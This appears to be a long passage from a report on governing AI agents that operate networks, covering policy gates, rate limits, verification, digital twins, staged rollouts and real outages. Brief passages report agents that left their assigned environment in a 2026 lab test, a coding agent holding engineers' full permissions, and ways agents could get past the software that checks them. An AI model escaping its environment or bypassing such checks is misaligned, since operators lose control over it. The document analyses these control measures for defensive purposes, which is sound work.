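An engineer can understand the rule "Do not touch critical links during busy hours", but a program also needs a list of the critical links, the busy hours, and an instruction for what to do when an agent requests a forbidden change. Putting the rule in the model's prompt does not enforce it, as PocketOS found, so engineers have to turn each rule into a check between the model's proposal and the equipment.

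### From a written rule to a refusal

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026) sets out such checks for an agent that runs on a router and consults an external language model. The model receives a structured description of the fault and returns a structured proposal, but it cannot log in to the router or run commands. If the reply is malformed, the agent calls a person instead of trying to interpret it.

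A well-formed proposal must then pass several tests:

1. The action must be in a catalogue that the developers fixed in advance, which gives each action's parameters, its risk class and whether it is reversible. The model cannot add entries.
2. The action must also be on the operator's allow list. If it is on the operator's block list as well, the block list wins.
3. The target must not be protected. Ports used for management access are always protected, and the operator can add others.
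4. Each parameter must fall within a safe range.
5. The agent must not have used up its rate limits.
6. The risk class must not exceed the operator's ceiling, which is "medium" by default. Anything riskier becomes a ticket that waits for a person's approval.

For example, an agent might be working on a router that exchanges routes with its neighbours through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The operator has allowed ordinary repairs, and the agent is within its rate limits.

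| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one neighbour to resend its routes | Goes ahead | Low risk |
| Reset the session with one neighbour | Goes ahead | Medium risk |
| Reset the sessions with all neighbours | Refused | Each action may have only one target |
| Change a link's routing cost to 200 | Waits for a person | High risk |
| Switch off the port "mgmt0" | Refused | Protected target |
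| Edit the filter on incoming routes | Refused | Banned in all circumstances |

The last row comes from a list of ten bans that even the operator cannot lift. The list also covers deleting any section of the configuration, changing who may log in, running arbitrary commands and operating without a working audit log.

Software often has to recognise a protected port by its name. Smith and Palin's patterns cover names that contain "mgmt" or "management" and names that begin with "lo", for loopback, an internal address that identifies a router. The patterns would accidentally protect a port labelled "London", which might prevent a useful repair. They would also miss a management port called "eth0", and switching it off could lock the engineers out. The draft therefore also requires the operator to supply an exact list of protected ports.

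If the agent cannot complete a check, it should assume the action is not allowed. For example, if it cannot read its count of recent repairs, it assumes it has reached the limit. The count comes from the permanent log, so restarting the agent does not reset it. Automatic repair is off by default, and an operator has to change two separate settings to turn it on.

Smith and Palin also require the agent to tell the model about the rules, so that the model makes fewer proposals that the checks reject. The checks still run on every proposal.

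A written policy cannot limit an agent that can bypass the software checking its actions. In the AWS Cost Explorer incident, the coding agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using it. In a laboratory test in July 2026, agents left the environment they had been assigned, so an operator cannot simply assume that an agent is isolated. The safest arrangement is to give only the checking software credentials that can change the equipment.

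### Limits on pace, sequence and timing

The draft's rate limits apply to each agent:

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per hour | 5 | 20 |
| Actions on one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Attempts at one problem before calling a person | 3 | 5 |
| Questions to the model per hour | 20 | 60 |

An operator "SHOULD NOT" exceed the maximums, a term that in internet standards means strong advice that allows exceptions.

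Each action may change only one thing, such as one port or one session with a neighbour. This makes the action easier to reverse and its effect easier to measure, but it does not guarantee that the effect stays small. In the earlier example of five power lines, one had already failed, and taking a second out of service brought down the remaining three. The draft does not require the agent to check, as Azure's system does, that the rest of the network has room for the traffic it is about to displace.

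Smith and Palin also forbid repairs in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, such as moving traffic off a port, changing the port and moving the traffic back. An agent may mispredict how such steps interact, or get stuck halfway. However, moving the traffic away first is often gentler, and the rule prevents this. An agent may switch off a busy port, if the operator allows that action, but may not move its traffic away beforehand.

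The agent must also make no repairs while routing is reconverging, that is, while routers are recalculating their paths after a change. It keeps monitoring and raising alarms during this time. Networks usually recover from reconvergence without help, and further changes can prolong it. The agent assumes reconvergence when it detects two or more critical problems in the same round of measurements, such as a lost neighbour and a burst of route updates. A rule like this would have been useful in January 2023, when one command caused routers across Microsoft's wide-area network to recalculate their paths. However, an agent that monitors only its own router may miss trouble that has not yet reached it.

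The draft is a proposal with no test results. Its authors, who work for the networking company Arrcus, say they drew it from experience with live networks. The IETF's page for the draft lists it as an individual submission and shows no sign that any working group has adopted it. It expired in September 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it. Other engineers have submitted drafts to the IETF on how to observe, stop and redirect network agents.

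One of these, posted at the IETF (2026) in July, argues that no fixed list can cover every way a language model might fail, because nobody can fully anticipate how these models behave. This is a good argument against relying on block lists, but a weaker one against allow lists, which refuse any action not on the list, even if nobody foresaw it. However, an allow list cannot catch a permitted action taken at the wrong moment, or a series of permitted actions that together cause harm.

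### Choosing among the permitted actions

Several repairs may pass the checks at once. Bilal and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among them:

a* = arg min over a ∈ M of (Impact(a) + λ · Risk(a)), subject to g(a, E, Π) = 1

- a is a possible action, and a* is the one the system should choose.
- M is the set of actions the operator has put on the table.
- Impact(a) is the harm to the service if the action goes as planned.
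- Risk(a) is the harm that might follow if it does not.
- λ sets how heavily risk counts against impact.
- E is the evidence the agent has collected, recorded as each tool call and its result.
- Π is the written policy.
- g is the gate, which gives 1 if the policy, approvals and required checks permit the action and 0 if they do not.

The survey leaves the units of impact and risk to whoever applies the formula. Suppose an operator measures both in thousands of customer-minutes of lost service, and a link has begun to drop traffic:

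| Action | Impact | Risk | Gate | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the traffic to another route | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Reset the link | 30 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Wait for an engineer | 60 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

With λ at 1, moving the traffic has the lowest total, but nobody has approved it, so the agent resets the link. With λ at 4, the agent waits. The gate g is a condition rather than a term in the total, so the agent cannot take an action that fails it, however low that action's total is.

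The example also shows why impact has to include the harm from leaving the fault alone. If waiting counted as zero impact, it would always be the preferred option.

Most of the draft's checks concern what the action is, what it touches, and how often the agent has done it. Bilal and colleagues suggest that the gate, g, could also test the action's consequences. For a cloud service, it might require that response times will probably stay within their target, that the action affects no more than a set number of users, and that every critical service remains reachable. These conditions are closer to what customers care about, but applying them requires predicting the effect of the change, which is the role of network verification. Even a gate that works perfectly enforces only the properties its designers wrote down, and it depends on the evidence it receives.

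The survey also suggests a test for vague instructions. If two different changes both satisfy the policy but would send some traffic along different paths, the policy doesn't specify clearly enough what the operator wants. The agent should ask the operator and record the answer before it drafts anything. This ambiguity is most common when two rules overlap and the policy doesn't state which takes priority.

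### A thousand agents, each within its limit

The "global" limit of five repairs an hour in Smith and Palin's draft applies across the targets of one agent, which normally looks after one router. The draft sets no combined limit for multiple agents. If 1,000 routers each run an agent, together they may make up to 5,000 repairs an hour at the default setting and 20,000 at the maximum.

The fleet would rarely use that whole allowance, but the danger is that many agents act for the same reason at the same time. Suppose a faulty software update makes all 1,000 routers report the same false alarm, and every agent resets one session with a neighbour. Each agent has used only one of its five repairs, but the network has lost 1,000 sessions within a minute or so, because an hourly limit does not spread the actions out. The rule about reconvergence would probably stop many agents from making a second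 repair, but only after all of them had made the first.

Limits on how often an agent may act on a single target have a similar gap. A link has a router at each end, and if a different agent manages each router, each agent treats its own port as the target. Two agents that may each act three times a day can then disrupt the same link six times a day.

To close these gaps, agents need a shared limit. Malik describes one in the Azure system, which caps how many devices its actions can affect at once and checks whether other work in progress could make the effect worse. A central service could enforce such a cap by issuing a permit for each repair. With ten permits and repairs that take two minutes, the fleet could make at most ten repairs at once and 300 an hour.

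Limiting the total number of simultaneous repairs is not enough, because two repairs can cut off a town if they hit both of the routers that serve it, while ten in ten different cities may be harmless. The permit service would also need a record of which devices back each other up, and would have to allow only one repair at a time in each group. It must check for a free permit and assign it in a single step, or two agents could claim the same one, much as two programs made conflicting changes to DNS records in the AWS outage of October 2025.

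If a permit service fails, no agent can repair anything. When a large fault uses up the permits or the agents' own hourly limits, the remaining cases go to people. A thousand agents each sending an urgent ticket could swamp the engineers when they need to think about the fault.

### Limits at a gate and limits learned in training

Developers can also try to build limits into the agent's own behaviour. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested this in CAGE Challenge 4, a simulator in which five agents defend a company's network against an intruder. The agents are small neural networks, not language models, and they learn by trial and error from a score.

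They can wipe and rebuild a machine, which removes the intruder but takes the machine offline. Silva allowed 50 rebuilds per run as a stand-in for acceptable downtime, and set separate, lower limits on rebuilds without visible evidence of an attack and on firewall changes.

Agents that learned only from the security score, which did not penalize rebuilds, exceeded the downtime budget in every run. Depending on the design, they averaged between 311 and 430 rebuilds, roughly six to nine times the budget.

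Silva then added two limits to one of these designs. The first is a penalty during training, whose weight λ adjusts itself after each batch of runs:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.01 × (J − B))

J is the average number of rebuilds in the batch and B is the budget. If the agents average 350 rebuilds against a budget of 50, λ rises by 3, and each rebuild carries a larger penalty in the next batch. The other limit is a gate that blocks further rebuilds in a run once the budget is used up.

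| Agents | Average rebuilds | Runs over budget | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Act at random | 426 | 100% | −5,149 |
| Trained on the score alone | 355 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Same design with penalty and gate | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |

The limits kept downtime within budget in all but two of 600 runs, but the limited agents defended the network slightly worse than agents that did nothing. An agent can comply with any list of prohibitions by doing nothing, so a low violation rate means little unless the agent also does its job.

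Silva introduced the penalty and the gate together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. A smaller test comes closer to isolating the gate's effect. Silva took a more elaborate design that was already trained and, without changing it, added a gate that predicts whether an action will lead to an overrun later in the run. The share of runs over the downtime budget fell from 13.8% to 5%. This suggests a gate can improve an agent without retraining it, although the test covered only 100 runs from one starting point. Firewall changes still averaged 105 per run, against a budget of 20.

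The elaborate design already included a simpler gate that blocked rebuilds once the budget was used up, but the design still exceeded the budget in 13.8% of runs. Part of the reason may be a small-scale version of the fleet problem. The gate checks each agent's action against the budget left at the start of the step, so when one rebuild remains, five agents can each use it.

Training changes how often an agent proposes something harmful, but it gives no assurance about situations unlike those the agent trained on. A gate works regardless of what the agent has learned, as long as the gate can recognise the action and the agent cannot bypass it. No operator should want to drop either, but if I had to choose one, I would drop the training, because a gate that refuses too much wastes the agent's time, while an agent with no gate can take down a network.

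### Earning and losing authority

Operators rarely set an agent's limits permanently. In the Azure system, an agent gains authority as its record improves. Malik lists five measures: the share of incidents resolved correctly without help, the time to resolution, the share of actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often actions are rolled back, and how often people overrule the agent. To move up a level, the agent must meet the threshold on all five for a minimum period.

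If failures in one category of incident exceed a threshold within a set time, the agent automatically drops to a lower level of authority for that category and keeps its authority elsewhere. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. If people repeatedly overrule the agent, this triggers a review, which may also lead to demotion.

Malik gives no values for these thresholds, but the values matter a great deal because a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. After 200 repairs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 repairs without a serious failure, all under conditions like those the agent will face next.

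The measures also count failures without accounting for their severity. An agent with 999 good repairs and one regional outage has a success rate of 99.9%. It would be demoted only after the outage, if at all, since one failure may not reach the threshold.

An agent's record also applies only to the model and tools that produced it. Smith and Palin require operators to review the rules whenever they install a new model or add a type of action, and after any incident in which the agent did unintended harm.

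### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services across the country, along with emergency calls. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore service. No AI agent was involved, but Rogers had loosened its controls on the change that caused the outage because of a good track record.

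Rogers initially rated the seven-phase upgrade of its core network "High" risk. After the earlier phases went well, the company's risk algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "Low", according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior staff or give it extra scrutiny.

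During that phase, staff tidying the configuration of some routers deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The information flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

The algorithm treated five successful changes as evidence about a sixth, different change. Even if all six had been identical, the evidence would have been weak, because five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Xona Partners concluded that rating a change to such a filter "Low" went against industry norms, regardless of how earlier changes had gone.

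The risk score that Bilal and colleagues propose would have treated the change differently:

Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Here Δ is the change, Blast estimates how much it could affect, Novelty measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the parts the change alters. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Earlier successful changes can lower only the novelty term, and only if they were similar to the new one. A lack of testing raises the score, whereas at Rogers a low score was the reason for not testing.

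Azure's scheme avoids part of this problem. It keeps a separate record for each category of incident, and promotion removes the need for human approval but keeps the automatic safety checks. The problem would remain if a category were broad enough to include both harmless and dangerous changes. Smith and Palin's draft bans agents from changing route filters regardless of their record, so an agent under its rules could not have deleted this one.

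The outage also showed that a rule protecting only the management ports may not preserve management access. Nobody had touched those ports, but Rogers's management network ran over the core that had crashed, so engineers working remotely could not reach the routers. Many could not reach each other either, because they used Rogers phones. The company had to send staff to the sites, along with SIM cards from other operators. It had also made several changes that night, which made it harder to tell which one to reverse, and it took about 14 hours to find the cause.

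Rogers has since limited how much routing information its core routers accept, built a separate management network and replaced the risk algorithm.

### When the policy system fails

Software that enforces policy can itself cause an outage. Google Cloud's incident report attributes its failure of 12 June 2025 to Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota.

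On 29 May, engineers added a new kind of quota check. They released it region by region, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. On 12 June, someone entered a policy with some fields left blank, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Requests that depended on Service Control failed.

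Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. In one of the largest regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies all queried the database at once and overloaded it.

Google had staged the release of the code but not of the policy that set off the crash. The same could happen to operations agents that all read their rules from one place, because a mistaken or blank entry on the allow list would reach every agent at once. Smith and Palin's draft covers the simplest case by requiring an agent to check new settings before loading them and to keep the old ones if the new ones are invalid. A rule that is valid but wrong would pass that check, so operators have reason to send policy changes to a small group of agents first.

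Google also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if one of its checks breaks. Smith and Palin want the opposite for agents, whose actions should stop when a check breaks. Both choices make sense because blocking customers' requests is itself an outage, while blocking an agent's repairs usually means only that an engineer has to make them. If one policy system handled both customers' requests and agents' actions with a single setting, a broken check would either cut off customers or let agents act unchecked.

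## Checking a change before it reaches the live network

A written policy can allow an agent to edit a router's filter, but a permitted edit could still cut off a hospital. Engineers therefore have to work out beforehand what a change will do. They can use formal verification to test whether the new configuration has certain properties, try the change on a digital twin, or calculate its blast radius and the spare capacity it would leave.

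### Proving properties of a configuration

Batfish is a widely used verification tool. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, explain that it uses a model of the routing protocols to derive from the configuration files where each router would send traffic. It then tests the result against the properties the operator wants. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use four kinds:

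- Reachability: traffic from a given router can reach a given range of addresses.
- Isolation: traffic from that router cannot reach the range.
- Waypointing: the traffic always passes through a particular router on the way.
- Load balancing: the traffic divides among a set number of paths.

Suppose a company has three branches, A, B and C, each with one router, and its emergency-call server is at C. Router A normally reaches C through B. It also has a slower direct link to C, which it uses only if its link to B fails. Every branch must be able to reach the server.

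The devices at branch C have addresses numbered 0 to 255, and the server is number 5. The company has retired devices 6 and 7, so an agent adds a filter at B to discard traffic from A to those two addresses. The agent gets one digit of the range wrong, so the filter discards traffic to addresses 0 to 7.

A verifier does not need to send test packets. It starts with every packet that A could send to C and calculates which ones get through each router:

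| Stage | Addresses before the change | Addresses after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A sends to B | 0–255 | 0–255 |
| B passes on to C | 0–255 | 8–255 |
| C delivers | 0–255 | 8–255 |
| Can branch A reach the server at 5? | Yes | No |

The check fails, and the verifier can give a packet from A to address 5 as a counterexample. Branches B and C can still reach the server, so an engineer who tested from either one would find nothing wrong. The direct link from A to C does not help, because the link from A to B still works and so A keeps using it.

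This way of calculating with whole sets of packets comes from header space analysis, published in 2012. It treats every possible packet header as a point in a space and every router as a function that moves or removes regions of that space. Batfish's *Validating the validator* (2020) describes a similar advantage, that the tool considers all traffic and not just a few flows.

### What a proof leaves out

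A proof applies to the model, and the real network may behave differently. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) interviewed network engineers to find out why few operators use verification. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, they blame the hand-built models, which leave out some features, represent others incorrectly and take a lot of work to maintain.

A configuration model normally leaves out bugs in the router software, so it would not have revealed the dormant software defect behind Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026. A tool like Batfish can show that a path exists without showing that it has room for the traffic. It also usually models the network after the routers have settled on their routes, so it could miss problems like the one on Microsoft's wide-area network in January 2023, which arose while the routers were still recalculating.

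The verifier also checks only the properties that someone wrote down. If the company had not listed the emergency-call server, the faulty filter would have passed. At Rogers in 2022, a verifier could have shown that deleting a filter would send far more routing information to the core routers, but only if someone had specified a limit.

Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing the network's behaviour before and after a change. In the example, the comparison would list addresses 0 to 7 as newly unreachable from A. An engineer who expected only 6 and 7 would notice the mistake, even if nobody had written a rule about the server. But a large change may produce thousands of differences, and someone has to decide which are intended.

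### The Swisscom trial

A digital twin can represent more of a network than a configuration model does. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation, emulation and physical copies. Simulation can model traffic and delays. Emulation runs router software on ordinary computers and can reveal quirks in a manufacturer's equipment, but it needs far more computing power. A physical copy is the most faithful, but it is usually small because of its cost.

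Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom operator, had a physical test laboratory, but a routine routing change still caused an outage. The change had passed all the standard laboratory tests, according to Outshift by Cisco, the equipment maker's unit for new products. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month trial in which Swisscom and Cisco recreated the outage.

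The change made two parts of the network share their routes. Auge and colleagues, who include engineers from both companies, appear to describe the same incident without naming the operator. A wrong setting made the shared routes look as if they had originated locally, so routers passed them back to the part of the network they came from, and some traffic then looped.

In the trial, one AI agent assessed which services the change might affect, another planned tests for those risks, and a third ran the tests on the twin. The faulty change failed the tests. Engineers used the test report to correct it, and the new version passed.

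This is weaker evidence than a trial on new changes would be. The engineers knew what had gone wrong and designed the trial to show that their system could catch it. The account also comes from the two companies themselves, and Cisco is working to build the system into its products.

Auge and colleagues tested two past incidents on a laboratory replica with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration. In the second, engineers had set up a new router to advertise a block of addresses, but it lacked routes to some of them. The core routers split traffic between the old and new routers, so half of the flows disappeared. A simple connectivity test would have passed half the time.

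The system blocked the faulty change in every run for both incidents, but it also blocked good ones. In the first incident, 57% of the changes it blocked were faulty, as were 90% in the second. Across eight invented scenarios, it caught 94% of the faulty changes, and 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty.

The researchers tested a good version and a faulty version of each invented scenario equally often, so the published figures imply that the system blocked more than half of the good changes. That would be a serious problem in practice, where most changes are good. If 20 of every 1,000 changes were faulty, a system with these error rates would block about 19 of them and more than 500 good ones.

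Many of the false alarms came from tests of side issues for which the twin lacked data. When the researchers counted only the test aimed at the main fault, the 64% rose to 89%. The agents used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so agents using a newer model might do better. In this design, a person reviews the report and makes the final decision.

The twin used Batfish and traffic simulation because the researchers had not yet added emulation. The results therefore do not show whether a twin can find bugs in router software.

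### How far a twin drifts from the network

A twin becomes misleading if someone changes the real network without updating the twin, or if the twin models a command incorrectly. There is little published evidence on how often this happens in live networks. The closest measurement comes from *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), by Labarta, Pahde and colleagues at a German research institute, Nokia and a Berlin university.

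Researchers built a symbolic model of a small emulated network with one router and six computers. Ten language models tried to repair faults in the emulated network, and the researchers replayed every command in the symbolic model. At each step, they compared which computers could reach each other in the two versions. The results matched in 98.2% of 31,480 steps. They had matched in 99.9% of cases before the first command, so most of the differences appeared as the language models made changes.

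The researchers excluded any repair session in which the model's prediction of lost traffic was wrong even once, which removed 9.1% of the steps. A twin of a national network would probably drift further, because it has to represent many more devices, some of which people may change by hand.

Even a small error in the twin can matter, because the same command may repair a network in one state and damage it in another, as with the router restart that disconnected a town in the earlier example. Operators can catch some of this drift by first checking whether the twin correctly predicts the network's current state. If it doesn't, they have little reason to trust its prediction about a change.

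### Spare capacity and other work in progress

Microsoft Azure's system checks for spare capacity and other work in progress, and it also estimates an action's blast radius. Malik explains that the software uses the network map to find which services and customers a failed action would affect. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and calls an engineer.

Malik reports that no action went beyond its predicted blast radius. The paper does not give the number of actions or the width of the predictions, and actions could easily stay within a very wide prediction.

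Power-grid operators use a related check called contingency analysis. Their software models the current state of the grid, removes one line or generator, and calculates where the power would flow. It repeats this for each important component and warns, for example, that losing one line would overload another by 20%. Operators usually test single losses but only selected pairs, because 1,000 components have 499,500 possible pairs.

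Operators could use the same method to approve or block an agent's changes. The software would apply the proposed change to the model of the network, then simulate the loss of each remaining component, one at a time. This is stricter than checking only whether the network can manage without the device the agent wants to restart.

Suppose three links to a city can carry 100 units of traffic each, and the total traffic is 180 units. An agent wants to take link 1 out of service for a repair. The other two would carry 90 units each, so a basic redundancy check would approve the repair. Contingency analysis would reject it, because if another link failed during the repair, the last one would have to carry all 180 units. The agent could wait until night, when the total falls below 100.

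After a fault, spare capacity is already low, so the stricter check might block the repair that would restore it. An operator might therefore use contingency analysis for routine work and let an engineer approve exceptions in an emergency.

Even the basic check can fail if it ignores other work in progress. Suppose one agent asks to take link 1 out of service for repair and, a few seconds later, another asks to do the same with link 2. All three links are still in service when the software checks each request, and either repair would be safe on its own, so it approves both. Link 3 then receives 180 units and fails.

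To prevent this, the software must treat approved work as if it has already begun. Once it approves the repair of link 1, it should assess the second request assuming only links 2 and 3 are available, and would therefore refuse it.

Auge and colleagues handle a similar problem by testing each change against a snapshot of the network. If another change alters the same layer of the network in the meantime, the system must update the snapshot and retest the first change.

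### The order of updates

A network can be safe before and after a change to several routers but unsafe while the change is under way. Suppose the company with three branches wants to take the link between B and C out of service. Router A must start sending traffic for C over its direct link, and B must start sending its traffic for C through A.

| Stage | A sends traffic for C to | B sends traffic for C to | Result |
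|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | B | C | Works |
| Only A has changed | C | C | Works |
| Only B has changed | B | A | Traffic loops between A and B |
| After both changes | C | A | Works |

A verifier that tests only the final configuration would approve this change in either order. Sending both commands at once does not solve the problem, because B may still apply its command first. The safe procedure is to change A, confirm that the new route works, and only then change B.

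If ten routers each need one change, the network can pass through 1,024 combinations of old and new settings. Engineers can avoid testing them all by choosing one order and checking the network's predicted state after each of the ten steps, provided the software waits for each step to finish before starting the next.

For some changes, there is no safe order in which to update the routers. Engineers may then install the new rules alongside the old ones and mark each packet so that every router handles it under the same set. Bilal and colleagues think the real challenge in changing a network is avoiding temporary faults during the update, since finding a correct configuration solves only part of the problem.

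### Agents that use a verifier

Protogeros and colleagues tested how well language models repair configurations without a verifier. Their benchmark has 231 simulated networks of 20 to 754 nodes, with up to eight faults each. The best of nine models, GPT-5.2, completely repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else.

*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to measure how much a verifier helps. The agents could read configuration files as needed and edit them in several steps. In some runs, the agents could also use Batfish to check which properties still failed and whether an edit had broken new ones.

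The scores below are percentages of all the properties that either the fault or the repair broke. For example, if a fault breaks 95 properties and an agent fixes 40 of them but breaks five others, it scores 40% for repairs and 5% for new damage.

| Model and method | Repaired | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, single prompt without tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent without Batfish feedback | 45.2% | 4.4% |
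| GPT-5 mini, agent with Batfish feedback | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent without Batfish feedback | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with Batfish feedback | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Batfish feedback cut new damage by about 70% for GPT-5 mini and by about half for Qwen3.5-9B. But GPT-5 mini also repaired less, perhaps because the feedback made it more cautious. Most of its improvement over the single prompt came from the other tools, before it received Batfish feedback.

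These results probably overstate the benefit in a real network. The test used Batfish both to give the agents feedback and to score their work, so it could not detect errors outside Batfish's model. It also checked only the finished configurations, so a repair could pass even if applying it would create a temporary loop.

The agents could still submit a repair that Batfish had found to be harmful, whereas a gate would reject it. *Soteria* (2026), which tested agents on airline customer-service tasks, suggests that enforcement makes a large difference. Checking the agents' plans in advance reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Neither model had any violations once the researchers added software that enforced the rules while the agents worked.

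*WirelessOpsAgent* (2026) reports an unsafe-action rate of about 8% in tests on wireless network operations with all its safeguards in place. Removing either of the two main safeguards raised the rate to about 69%.

The kind of checker also matters. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), only a third of the configurations that a model wrote had valid syntax. A syntax checker helped the model correct 87.5% of the errors, but none of the configurations was right with that checker alone. Accuracy reached 77% when the system also gave the model a description of the relevant parts of the network.

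A second language model may be a poor substitute for a formal check. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) gave two models 24 sets of network evidence with planted defects, such as an outdated reading. Both models accepted all 24. A simple rule-based program rejected them all, although the researchers had written its rules for those kinds of defect.

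Operators may also want a language model to write the tests, as in the Swisscom trial. *NetConfArena* (2026) warns that such a test can contain the same misunderstanding of a protocol as the agent it checks. Its developers reduce this risk by running each test on emulated devices with a known correct configuration. If that configuration fails, something in the test or its set-up is wrong.

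## Detecting, stopping and reversing a harmful change

Some harmful changes will pass every check. The damage then depends on how quickly operators can notice the change, stop it and undo it.

### How much time there is

Operators can contain a failure only if

detection time + decision time + action time < spread time

Operators can contain a fault if they respond within its spread time, which is the time from the start of the fault until it leaves the part of the network they can cut off from the rest. They can do this by responding faster or by making failures spread more slowly.

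Waiting for a person's approval adds to the decision time. Malik notes that network failures can cascade within seconds, while people take minutes to hours to investigate and repair them. In the Iberian blackout, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected. Only equipment that engineers had set up in advance could have acted in that time.

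People can respond in time when a failure spreads slowly. In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced a program to remove internet address blocks that customers no longer wanted announced to other networks. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program left a value blank in a request, so the server returned every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting deletion. The program began withdrawing them at 17:56 UTC. Engineers learned of the problem at 18:13 and stopped the program at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks.

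At that pace, about 22 blocks a minute, the program would have taken more than three hours to withdraw them all, so stopping it after 50 minutes prevented three quarters of the withdrawals. The same response would have prevented none if the program had withdrawn every block at once.

Smith and Palin want an agent to do nothing and call a person when it is unsure whether a repair would help, because a missed repair usually does less harm than a wrong one. This is sensible when the problem is not getting worse. If a link has failed and its traffic has moved to a backup with enough room, customers lose little while an engineer spends 15 minutes on the problem. But if retries are flooding a service, a 15-minute delay may turn a slowdown into an outage. Operators therefore have to decide beforehand which emergency actions need no approval.

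### Releasing a change in stages

A staged rollout slows the spread of a bad change. For example, an agent that has to update 2,000 routers might update 20 at the start, 200 more after 30 minutes and the remaining 1,780 after 60 minutes.

| When the fault becomes visible | Routers that already have the change |
|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 20 |
| After 45 minutes | 220 |
| After 70 minutes | 2,000 |

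These figures assume that the rollout stops as soon as the fault is visible. If the fault appears after 55 minutes and an engineer needs ten minutes to decide whether to stop the rollout, the last 1,780 routers will receive the change in the meantime. The rollout should therefore wait for a healthy result before each stage instead of continuing until someone stops it.

Whether a canary test catches a fault depends on the size of the canary group as well as the waiting time. If a fault affects one router in 100 at random, the chance of including an affected router is 18% with a group of 20 and 89% with a group of 220. Neither a larger group nor a longer wait will reveal a fault whose trigger is absent, like the Microsoft defect that lay dormant for more than three months.

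Cloudflare releases new software to its own employees first, then to customers on its free plan, and then to the rest. According to Cloudflare (2026), each team must define which measurements indicate success or failure, how fast the rollout proceeds and what happens if a stage fails. The least critical groups get updates sooner and more often, which protects the most important services but exposes free customers to more of the risk.

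Staging is less useful for many of agents' repairs. A repair to a single router can't be tried on a smaller group first, and during an outage an hour's delay may do more harm than the change would. Such repairs depend more on spare capacity and a reliable rollback.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a program. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network within seconds, so the software could keep up with attackers.

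Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused the query that built the file to return duplicate entries. The duplicates increased the number of features in the file from about 60 to more than 200, the limit for the software that handles customers' traffic. That software crashed when it tried to read the file.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
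| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the harm to two services by bypassing the newer software |
| 13:37 | Engineers work on restoring an earlier version of the file |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally again |
| 17:06 | All services have recovered |

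The automated test detected the problem in three minutes, but engineers needed almost three more hours to stop new files from going out. Even an immediate response would have been too late to contain the failure, because each bad file reached the whole network in seconds.

Cloudflare rolled out the database change gradually, which made the failure harder to diagnose. A query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to fail at the same time. Cloudflare did not stage the rollout of the file that the database produced, even though that file directly affected customers' traffic.

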